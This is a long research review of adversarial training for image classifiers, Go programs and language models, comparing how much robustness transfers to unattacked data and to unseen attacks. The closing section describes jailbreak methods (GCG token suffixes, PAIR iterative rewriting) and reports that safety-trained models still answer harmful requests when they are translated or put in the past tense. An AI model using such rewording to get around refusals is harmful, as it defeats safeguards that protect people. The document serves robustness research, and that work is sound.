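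Attacking the easiest images first worked much worse than attacking the most difficult first. Choosing images at random did about as well as choosing the most difficult, on every dataset and at every share of attacked images, which Losch and colleagues had not expected. Better measures of difficulty hardly helped. With 5,000 attacked images from CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 21.0% using entropy, and 21.9% and 22.3% using two alternative measures.

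Choosing images at random was also safer than choosing the hardest ones. Under the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, attacking only the hardest tenth of the images during training left robust accuracy at 0% on both CIFAR datasets, but attacking a random tenth or the easiest tenth did not cause this collapse. Losch and colleagues compare it to catastrophic overfitting, which can follow training with single-step attacks. A more careful attack during training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

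### New tasks

A developer may want to train a robust network once and reuse it. Losch and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet classes with part of the data attacked. They then replaced the last layer with a small new classifier and trained only that classifier on another dataset, freezing the other layers to protect them from the damage that further training can do.

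When each attacked image had the same weight as each clean one, little robustness transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. A network trained with attacks on ten of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes reached 8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Giving each attacked image nine times the weight, so that the ten attacked classes together counted as much as the 90 clean ones, raised this to 30%.

Giving attacked and clean images equal total weight makes little sense when most classes are attacked. With 90 classes attacked, each attacked image would get only a ninth of the weight of a clean one. Losch and colleagues therefore always weighted attacked images more heavily, using a weight of 18 when ten classes were attacked and 1.1 when ninety were.

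With this heavier weighting, attacking 30% of the images came close to full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, on a dataset of flowers and on one of everyday objects. According to the paper's conclusion, it achieved 90% of the robustness of full adversarial training. On photographs of house numbers, models trained on CIFAR-100 with 15,000 images attacked did slightly better than those trained with all 50,000 attacked, at about 22% against 20%.

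The heavier weighting made the original network worse at the CIFAR-100 classes that were not attacked during training, while the reused network improved. This is probably because the frozen layers had learned features that withstand perturbation, but the original last layer had become biased towards the attacked classes. Replacing that layer would remove the bias and keep the features.

### Features that classes share

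The most natural explanation for the plateau is that much of what a network learns from attacked images of cats also applies to images of trucks. To classify the attacked cats, its early layers have to respond to edges and textures that a small perturbation can't easily erase, and images of trucks contain such edges too. Once the network has learned these features, it learns little from attacks on more images.

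The cause of the measured transfer is inferred, but the reuse experiments support the inference well. A new classifier trained on frozen layers could hardly be robust if small perturbations changed the output of those layers, so at least some of the robustness must lie in features that several tasks can use.

Shared features cannot be the whole explanation. After full adversarial training, the network classifies 41% of attacked cats correctly. When training attacked only one other class, the figure for cats was well below that, whichever class was chosen. Some of the robustness therefore depends on attacking the class itself, or at least a wider range of images than one class contains.

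Losch and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the attacked images matters more than their difficulty, since attacking a random selection works about as well as attacking the hardest images. As a rough test, their results show 39% robust accuracy after attacking 5,000 cat images and 52% after attacking 5,000 difficult images from all ten classes. Diversity is a plausible explanation for the 13-point gap, but the network attacked only on cats could also have learned to treat perturbed images as cats. Losch and colleagues did not measure diversity directly, so its role remains a conjecture.

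### Easy, hard and redundant images

Gains may also flatten because attacking many of the images adds little to training. If a network already classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, no allowed perturbation can change its answer, so the network has little to learn from the attack. The poor results of attacking the easiest images first are consistent with this explanation.

Including difficult images in adversarial training can lower robust accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training. It then removed images from adversarial training entirely, whereas Losch and colleagues had kept the unattacked images as clean examples. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to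 49.71%.

An adversarially trained network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in its training set and 0% when they were not, because it had memorised those images and learned nothing that helped with others like them. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest images or only the 10,000 hardest. Robust accuracy on the test set was 39.56% after training on the easiest images and 8.68% after training on the hardest, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With ordinary training, the two groups gave nearly the same clean accuracy, 78.46% and 77.60%.

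Another experiment assigned random labels to the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy barely changed, although clean accuracy fell. Assigning random labels to the 5,000 easiest images instead reduced both. The correct labels of the hardest tenth of the images therefore add almost nothing to a network's robustness, at least under this threat model.

This seems to contradict the good results Losch and colleagues got by attacking difficult images first. Attack strength probably explains the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images helped less as they reduced the allowed perturbation, and most of Losch and colleagues' experiments used a fairly mild limit. When Losch and colleagues switched to a limit of 8 out of 255 per pixel, attacking only the hardest tenth failed completely. A difficult image may keep some usable robust features under a weak attack but none under a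 strong one.

Removing hard images raised robust accuracy until about 20% of the data was gone, after which robust accuracy declined. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70% when the first 10,000 images were removed. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the hard images and train the network to be less certain about them.

### The trade-off with clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so gains might flatten when the network can no longer become more robust by giving up clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate on clean data.

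As an illustration, suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1, equally often. One strong input equals the answer 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. Thousands of weak inputs each equal 0.1 times the answer plus noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may move every input by 0.2. This can't change the strong input's sign, but when the answer is +1, it can move the average of the weak inputs from 0.1 to −0.1, as if the answer were −1. The same attack works in the other direction when the answer is −1.

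A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds up the weak inputs can be right almost every time on clean data, because their noise cancels out, but it is wrong almost every time under attack.

Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies 1% of clean examples. On 5% of clean examples, the strong input has the wrong sign and the weak inputs point to the right answer. The classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so when the two disagree, it must follow the weak inputs at least four times out of five. After an attack, the weak inputs are wrong, and they disagree with the strong input whenever it is right. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 1/5, or 19%.

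Raghunathan and colleagues' objection to two earlier proofs also applies here, because the attack changes the best possible answer. The argument shows that a conflict is possible, but not that one exists for real images.

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, lets the developer choose a position on this trade-off. Its loss, as Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, write it, is

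loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ × KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and KL measures how different two such lists are. The first term trains the network to label the clean image correctly, and the second trains it to give the same output after the attack, whether or not that output is correct. A larger λ usually increases robustness and lowers accuracy on clean images.

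Losch and colleagues combined TRADES with their fixed subsets. With 10% of CIFAR-10 attacked, adding TRADES at λ = 12 raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 57.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.0%. With all of it attacked, robust accuracy was 69.0% both without TRADES and with it at λ = 6. Networks that train on few attacked images can therefore give up clean accuracy to gain robustness, but this doesn't raise the robust accuracy reached when all the images are attacked.

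The main results are also evidence against the trade-off as the cause of the plateau. If it were the cause, clean accuracy should keep falling as more images are attacked. But when the attacked share rose from 50% to 100%, clean accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 89.2%, while robust accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy and nearly all of the gain in robustness came before the attacked share reached 50%.

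Part of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may come from differences between images. Ge and colleagues tracked the probability a network gave to the correct class of each attacked image during training. They then varied the weights on the two terms of the TRADES loss for the 30% of images with the lowest probabilities and the 30% with the highest. Putting more weight on clean accuracy for the low group improved clean accuracy but led to severe robust overfitting. Putting more weight on robustness improved robustness more, and reduced clean accuracy less, when they did it for the high group than for the low group. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' view that a network learns robustness mainly from images it can already classify correctly under attack.

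A developer can also postpone the choice until after training. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. When the two had roughly equal weight, accuracy under an attack on the combination jumped from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust network achieved alone. Clean accuracy fell only slowly as the robust network's weight increased further.

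### Clean and attacked copies of the same image

The attacked share is the percentage of original training images that have an attacked copy. It is separate from the mix of clean and attacked images in each batch, the small group of images used for one update of the weights. If a developer makes an attacked copy of every image and also trains on the clean originals, the attacked share is 100%, whatever the mix in each batch.

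Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained networks on attacked copies of ImageNet images and varied how many of the clean originals they included. Accuracy against a 2,000-step PGD attack rose from 20.9% with every original included to 39.2% with none. It did not plateau as the clean share fell, and removing the last clean images still raised it measurably.

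Xie and Yuille traced most of this harm to batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals by their average and spread over the current batch. Clean and attacked images produced quite different averages and spreads, and statistics computed from a mixture suited neither. When the network kept separate statistics for the two kinds of image, it reached 38.3% while still training on all the clean originals. However, the user of such a network has to pick one set of statistics without knowing whether a new image is attacked.

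Losch and colleagues also mixed clean and attacked images in their batches, yet their networks did nearly as well with half the data attacked as with all of it. Xie and Yuille allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16, which may have made their attacked images differ much more from the clean ones.

Results from smaller experiments differ on the best mixture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports that batches of half clean and half attacked images slightly improved clean accuracy and usually reduced robust accuracy by a similar amount. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), attacking more than half of each batch did not significantly improve robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to 1%. That looks like an early example of the plateau, but the experiment used single-step attacks, and training on them gave little protection against attacks with several steps.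 The gains could have flattened because the network had learned to handle an easy test.

### Later tests on images

These experiments are old, and their networks were small even for the time. Two recent papers test a related method, in which the algorithm chooses a new subset to attack in every batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacked 25% of each batch, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) attacked 20% or 30%.

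Choosing new images to attack in each batch is a weaker restriction than attacking only a fixed subset. If the algorithm attacks a random 20% of images in each batch, the chance that it has missed a particular image is 0.8^10, or about 11%, after ten passes through the data, and about 1% after twenty. These experiments show whether developers can attack each image less often, but they provide less evidence about whether robustness spreads to images that are never attacked.

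On CIFAR-10, under PGD attacks with a limit of 8 out of 255, the robust accuracies were:

| Images attacked in each batch | Ye and colleagues (25%) | Asante and colleagues (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (100%) | 38.02% | 36.09% |
| Random | 30.23% | 31.95% |
| Mostly those nearest to a wrong answer | 40.25% | 31.92% |
| Those with the least stable outputs | – | 38.49% |

Attacking a random fifth or quarter of the training data gave 80% to 89% of the result from attacking all of it, so the gains flattened here too. The flattening was less pronounced on CIFAR-100, where Asante and colleagues got 10.22% from attacking a random 20% of the data and 14.21% from attacking all of it.

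The two papers disagree about whether it helps to favour images that the network is close to misclassifying. Ye and colleagues gained ten points over random choice this way, but Asante and colleagues found no gain with the same method. Their own method alters each image slightly, for instance by flipping or shifting it, and attacks the images for which the network's output changes most. On all three datasets of colour photographs, it did better than attacking every image.

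The evidence is not yet enough to conclude that attacking all the training data is harmful. Both papers report only PGD results, although Ye and colleagues announce an AutoAttack test. Ye and colleagues' attack may also have been too weak, since their ordinarily trained network kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, where Asante and colleagues found 0.00%. Asante and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of only 83.46%, compared with 95.2% for the large network of Mądry and colleagues. This gap suggests that Asante and colleagues trained only briefly, which matters because a poorly trained baseline is easier to beat.

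The savings in time are uncertain too. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) reports training 2 to 3.5 times faster, with comparable robustness, by attacking only the images most vulnerable to attack. Ye and colleagues cut training from 256 minutes to 199. But when Asante and colleagues ran that method, it took about 100 minutes, compared with 19 for attacking every image, so choosing the images can evidently take longer than attacking them.

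### Language models

Small-scale experiments with text show something similar. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) fine-tuned language models to classify text and made adversarial versions of 25% to 100% of the film reviews in one training set. Attacking a larger share did not always make the model more robust. The result was the same for a second set with longer reviews, where the attack was slower and the shares ranged only from 5% to 20%.

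*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter model to answer questions about a passage. The adversarial examples came from AddSent, a collection of passages with an added sentence meant to mislead the model. Without adversarial examples in its training data, the model answered 53.99% of the AddSent questions exactly right. This rose to 64.78% with 10% adversarial examples and 66.57% with 20%, but mixtures with 30%, 40% or 50% did worse.

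Beyond 20%, performance falls rather than levelling off. The paper attributes this to the model's size, hypothesising that such a small network can't learn the misleading passages and still remember the ordinary ones. Comparing models of different sizes would test this. After training with 20% adversarial examples, the model did better on the misleading passages than on ordinary ones, where it scored 62.85%. The two sets contain different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the model may have learned to recognise AddSent's extra sentences by how they look. The model also has only 14 million parameters, so its best mixture is little guide to what a large language model would need.

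### Why the plateau is not a ceiling

Increasing the attacked share can only make a network as robust as full adversarial training on the same images would, so the plateau at 69% is not a limit for all networks. Larger networks, more data and better training recipes have made full adversarial training much more effective since Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

The plateau may also be consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, because an unattacked image is still an example. Attacking another 25,000 images doesn't add any examples to the training set. In Schmidt and colleagues' mathematical model, the learner becomes robust by averaging many clean inputs, without seeing any attacks. Real networks have practically no robustness unless they see some attacks, but once they have seen enough, the unattacked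 images may supply much of what remains to be learned.

Two CIFAR-10 results fit this reading. Losch and colleagues lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy when they left the 10,000 easiest images unattacked, while Lee and colleagues lost 2.1 points when they removed the 10,000 easiest images altogether. The threat models and measures of difficulty differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would compare leaving half the images unattacked with deleting them, using the same network and threat model.

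If unattacked images help this much, a developer with a fixed amount of compute might do better to attack half as many images and use the compute saved to train on new ones. But Losch and colleagues trained on at most about 260,000 images, making 150 to 200 passes over them. The strongest CIFAR-10 networks train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and use each one only a few times, so their gains could flatten at a quite different share of attacked images.

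## Do robust image classifiers and game players withstand attacks they were not trained on?

When Losch and colleagues found robustness spreading to classes that training had never attacked, the test attack made the same kind of change as the training attack. A real attacker can choose another kind. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports how an image classifier fared after adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel:

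| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limit on each pixel (as in training) | 51.4% |
| Limit on the overall length of the perturbation | 59.5% |
| Changes of colour | 62.5% |
| Small spatial distortions | 14.9% |
| Whichever of the four works best on the image | 11.9% |

The classifier's accuracy averages 47% over the four attacks, but falls to 11.9% when an attacker can pick the best attack for each image.

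### Two distance measures

Suppose a classifier has two inputs. Under a per-input limit, an attacker may change each input by up to 1, so the allowed changes form a square. Under a total limit, the attacker may change the two inputs by a combined 1.5, so the allowed changes form a diamond. The tips of the diamond extend beyond the sides of the square, because the attacker can change a single input by the full 1.5. The corners of the square lie outside the diamond, because changing both inputs by 1 is a total change of 2.

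A classifier that changes its answer when the first input rises by more than 1.2 is safe under the per-input limit but not under the total limit. One that changes its answer when the sum of the inputs rises by more than 1.8 is safe under the total limit but not under the per-input limit, because an attacker with the per-input limit can raise the sum by 2.

The two shapes differ much more when there are many inputs. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds up to a total change of about 96. Under a total limit of 12, a common choice, an attacker can't do that but can turn four black pixels white.

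In the two-input example, a boundary further away would withstand both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data no such boundary exists. They used the artificial problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where changing every input by 0.2 reverses the many weak inputs but not the strong one. A total change of 2 can reverse the strong input, but if there are 10,000 weak inputs averaging 0.1 times the correct answer, it hardly affects their sum, which is about 1,000.

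No classifier can do well against both attacks. Suppose one attack reverses the weak inputs of an example whose answer is +1, and the other flips the strong input of an example whose answer is −1. Both examples now have a strong input that usually equals +1 and weak inputs that average −0.1. A classifier cannot tell them apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its average error under the two attacks is therefore at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

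Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for per-pixel changes and small rotations. As in the earlier proofs based on this problem, the perturbations change the best possible answer, and real images may contain features that withstand both attacks.

### Training against several kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh tested how much of this conflict appears in practice by training networks against several kinds of perturbation at once. For each image, they computed a perturbation of every kind and trained on either all of them or only the one with the highest loss.

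The CIFAR-10 experiments used two kinds of attack, one that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 and one whose changes could total about 7.8 across the image. A network trained only on per-pixel changes had 71.0% robust accuracy against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either kind. Training on the worse of the two raised the 16.4% to 61.1%. That was about five points lower than networks trained on a single kind, which each reached at least 66.2% against that kind. When the attacker could choose between per-pixel changes and rotations and shifts, training on both gave 65.7% robust accuracy, compared with 8.7% after training on per-pixel changes alone.

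An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack on the same image, using part of the pixel limit and part of the rotation limit. Training had included both kinds but not the combination, which reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits.

Training itself also failed on the digits. Networks trained on three distance measures at once kept only about 50% accuracy under the strongest attacks, although they had looked much better under gradient-based ones. Most pixels in these images are black, and the networks had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. This defends well against small changes to every pixel, but an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot can push them past the threshold. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so PGD, which follows the gradient, can fail to find these changes. This problem is called gradient masking,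 and attacks that don't use gradients succeeded where PGD failed. The same threshold explains why PGD had overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier when they switched to another distance measure.

### DUMB and DUMBer

In these tests, the attacker has access to the defended network. Many real attackers don't, so they have to train their own network, attack it, and hope that the resulting images also fool the target, as they often do. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adversarial training helps against such attackers.

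DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the three things that may differ between attacker and defender. Marchiori and colleagues trained classifiers to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each of these three tasks, they collected one set of images from Bing and another from Google. They used three network architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) and four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which makes 24 configurations per task. The attacker and defender each have one configuration, and the two may match on all three properties, on some or on none.

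Marchiori and colleagues trained each configuration in ten ways, which makes 240 networks per task and 720 in total. One way used only clean images. The other nine used 80% clean images and 20% altered ones, which contained:

- FGSM perturbations, PGD perturbations or both, at about six times the usual pixel limit
- perturbations computed on other architectures
- perturbations that grew during training, either prepared in advance ("curriculum") or computed on the network as it trained ("adaptive")
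- random noise of two kinds, or a mixture of simple image changes

Only adaptive training fits the usual meaning of adversarial training, in which the attack keeps responding to the current weights.

The test used 13 attacks. Seven were algorithms that computed perturbations on the attacker's network, and six were simple changes such as blurring, inverting the colours or covering part of the image with a black box. The test covered 129,600 combinations of attack, attacker and defender. Performance on clean images barely changed, except that training on both FGSM and PGD perturbations lowered it by about 4%.

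Marchiori and colleagues measured the benefit of adversarial training as the proportion by which it reduced an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeded 50% of the time on the ordinary network and 20% of the time on the adversarially trained one, the benefit is 60%. If the success rate rose from 4% to 6%, the benefit is −50%.

Adversarial training helped most against strong attacks and when attacker and defender used the same architecture. For attacks that had fooled the ordinary network at least 60% of the time, adaptive training often cut their success rate by more than 60%, and by up to 97% on bicycles and motorbikes. Training on simple image changes helped less but more consistently, and did little against the strongest attacks.

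Adversarial training made the attack more successful in 20.5% of the evaluations, with an average benefit of −36%. These failures were about twice as common when the attacker and defender had different architectures. Such pairings made up two thirds of the total but 81% of the failures. When the attacker and defender matched in every respect, the failure rate was roughly 8%, since these pairings made up one in 24 of the total and produced 1.6% of the failures.

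Most failures did little harm in absolute terms. In 73% of them, the attack had succeeded less than about 20% of the time on the ordinary network, so doubling its success rate would add at most about 20 percentage points. Against attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time, failures were rare and the average loss was under 3%. Adaptive training did best overall but had the worst average loss when it failed, at 53%. Two of the seven computed attacks, DeepFool and Square Attack, caused 47% of the failures.

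Many of the negative results came from the hardest task, telling men from women. On that task, adversarial training helped much less when the attacker's images came from the other search engine. Marchiori and colleagues recommend adversarial training mainly against attacks that would do serious damage.

The benefits are probably overstated for an attacker who adapts. Marchiori and colleagues call an attack white-box when attacker and defender fully match, but even in those attacks they computed the perturbations on a network that had not been adversarially trained. Perturbations computed on such a network had been much weaker against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network than perturbations computed on that network itself.

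### Adversarially trained Go programs

In the board game Go, an attack is a way of playing that leads a program into positions it misjudges. Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go because the best programs play far better than any person, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a program that resists attacks doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and learned to beat it in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo with a cyclic attack, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the attacker captures it.

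Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For each, they trained new attackers that could query the defended program's network on any position but could not see its weights. The amount of search matters because KataGo examines possible continuations before each move. They estimate that 64 search steps (called visits) per move are enough for superhuman play.

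| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, Dec 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, Dec 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
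| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Hand-written positions.** KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But further training produced cyclic attackers that beat them, and one attacker found an unrelated weakness. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The network's inputs mark the moves that this rule forbids.

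Tseng and colleagues then spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker to beat the Go program and training the program to beat that attacker. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but it often lost to the last attacker, which it had not faced in training. It also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the program it had started from.

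This defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when the defended KataGo searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The original attacker still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo when it searched ten million steps per move.

**A different architecture.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without adaptation and 78% after retraining. The high compute figure in the table is partly due to the program's short training, and most of the attacker's compute went into the original attack on KataGo.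 *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two architectures, which Tseng and colleagues consider more robust but still vulnerable.

The programs failed to learn a general idea that amateurs pick up quickly: a player can defend against the cyclic attacks just by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The attackers that beat defended programs varied the ring's size and position and the arrangement of the stones inside it. People find these variants barely different and equally easy to answer. The programs had seen many rings during training, but what they learned did not carry over smoothly from one variant to the next.

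Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, though they did not test this. A program that only plays opponents that play as it does may never reach the positions it would need to learn from to correct its mistakes.

### Would more attacks or more rounds close the gap?

Training may have covered too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But in the repeated rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program.

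In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 21 kinds of attack on images, many more than Tramèr and Boneh had. These included artificial snow and fog, blur, whirlpool distortions and changes limited by three distance measures. They started from a CIFAR-10 network already trained against per-pixel changes.

Training briefly against one kind of attack at a time reduced robust accuracy overall, when the changes were added up across the kinds of attack compared. Training on most of the weather-like and distorting attacks reduced robustness to pixel-limited attacks, while training on pixel-limited attacks usually helped against the others.

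Mixing kinds of attack worked much better. Wang and colleagues' method picks one kind for each weight update, favouring those that have recently reduced the loss without undoing progress on the others. Average robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.3%. Computing all 21 attacks for every update took about 20 times as long and gave almost the same average robust accuracy, 51.5%. Training on a broad set of attacks therefore need not take much longer than training on a narrow one.

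It is less clear that training on many attacks protects against those left out. Wang and colleagues also added the attacks to the training in groups of three, measuring robustness to every group after each addition. Average robustness improved steadily, though robustness to the pixel-limited attacks declined slightly. But robustness to two of the groups, one containing blur and the other whirlpool distortions, improved clearly when those groups were themselves added. Robustness to another group hardly changed when other attacks were added. That pattern suggests the network mostly learned each kind separately. The averages also don't show how the network would do against an attacker who picks the most effective of the 21 attacks, and the gap between an average and a worst case can be large, as it was with 47% and 11.9%.

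Developers can add a new kind of attack to training once they discover it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports training a classifier for ten more passes through the data, using whichever attack, per-pixel or spatial, was worse for each image. Accuracy against spatial distortions rose from 14.9% to 57.4%. Accuracy against per-pixel changes fell from 51.4% to 44.1%, but accuracy against an attacker who could choose among four kinds of attack rose from 11.9% to 41.0%.

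More encouragingly, adding a regularising term to the original training more than doubled accuracy against the spatial attack, to 34.8%, before the network had seen any spatial distortions. This is real robustness to an unfamiliar attack, but far less than direct training achieves. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) is more pessimistic about the field and describes the gains from multi-attack training, new loss functions, larger networks and ensembles as limited. However, the jump from 11.9% to 41.0% is hard to call limited, and the paper is arguing for a different approach.

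Repeated rounds of adversarial training have had mixed results outside Go. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports an arms race between a wind-farm controller and an attacker that falsified the controller's sensor readings. In the fourth round, the controller's performance dropped sharply because it had lost the ability to handle correct readings. A different attack schedule did better in nearly every round, so the order of attacks in training can matter as well as their number.

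Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a population of opponents, which should offer more variety than one opponent at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Two population methods made the players harder to exploit than ordinary training did, but newly trained opponents could still exploit them.

Training against varied opponents may also fail to protect players from attacks that change the game itself. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some legal moves from players trained by self-play in poker and other small games. The players did not recover even with extended training. The attacker was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a small poker variant and 4.8 times as effective in a larger one.

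The best recent evidence that repeated rounds of adversarial training help comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model together. The defender's resistance to attacks it had not trained on rose almost continuously, and ended higher than when the attackers did not adapt. The Go experiment had only nine rounds, and its attackers took a lot of compute, so it leaves open whether training on hundreds of varied attacks that took less compute would have taught the program to recognize rings in general.

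## Do adversarially trained language models withstand prompts unlike those in training?

Adversarial training makes language models much harder to attack with prompts like those in training, and often with related ones, but it has worked less well against ordinary rewording. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes models that refuse elaborate machine-made attacks but answer the same harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

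### Words in place of pixels

PGD doesn't work directly on text because it changes an input in many small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can add, delete or replace a token, but can't change it slightly, the way they could darken a pixel. Text also has no equivalent of the pixel limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

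Some attacks on text still resemble attacks on images, in that they change the input but not the correct label. For example, an attacker can alter a claim that a model has to judge true or false by swapping words for synonyms, adding typing errors or using letters that look alike. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with such attacks in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*.

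Chatbot developers usually want to prevent harmful output. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as a possible trigger for a harmful reply, and they allow an attack to change the prompt's meaning. The threat model can then include any text.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also have to measure how often it answers harmless requests. Another language model usually judges which replies are harmful. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked some of these judgments by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks counted as successful may have been false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of models by robustness depends on how success is measured.

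Two attacks appear in most of these studies. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of tokens to a request. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies.

### Perturbing prompts, embeddings or activations

The most direct method is to train on attack prompts. R2D2 (2024) ran GCG during training and taught the model to refuse the resulting prompts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 used 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, compared with 20 for the paper's own method, continuous adversarial training.

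Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. These numbers can change by small amounts, so an attack much like PGD works on them. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with about 26 minutes for R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

The method minimises the sum of three terms:

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | harmless prompt)

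Here x is a harmful request, and δ is the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful, since without it the model may learn to refuse everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings (continuous training) helped against real prompts, even though such embeddings generally don't match any real tokens, as *MixAT* (2025) points out. Against one 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after continuous training. The same kind of fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the perturbations must have caused the improvement. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, so 10% is four successes. Xhonneux and colleagues also report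 a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four models.

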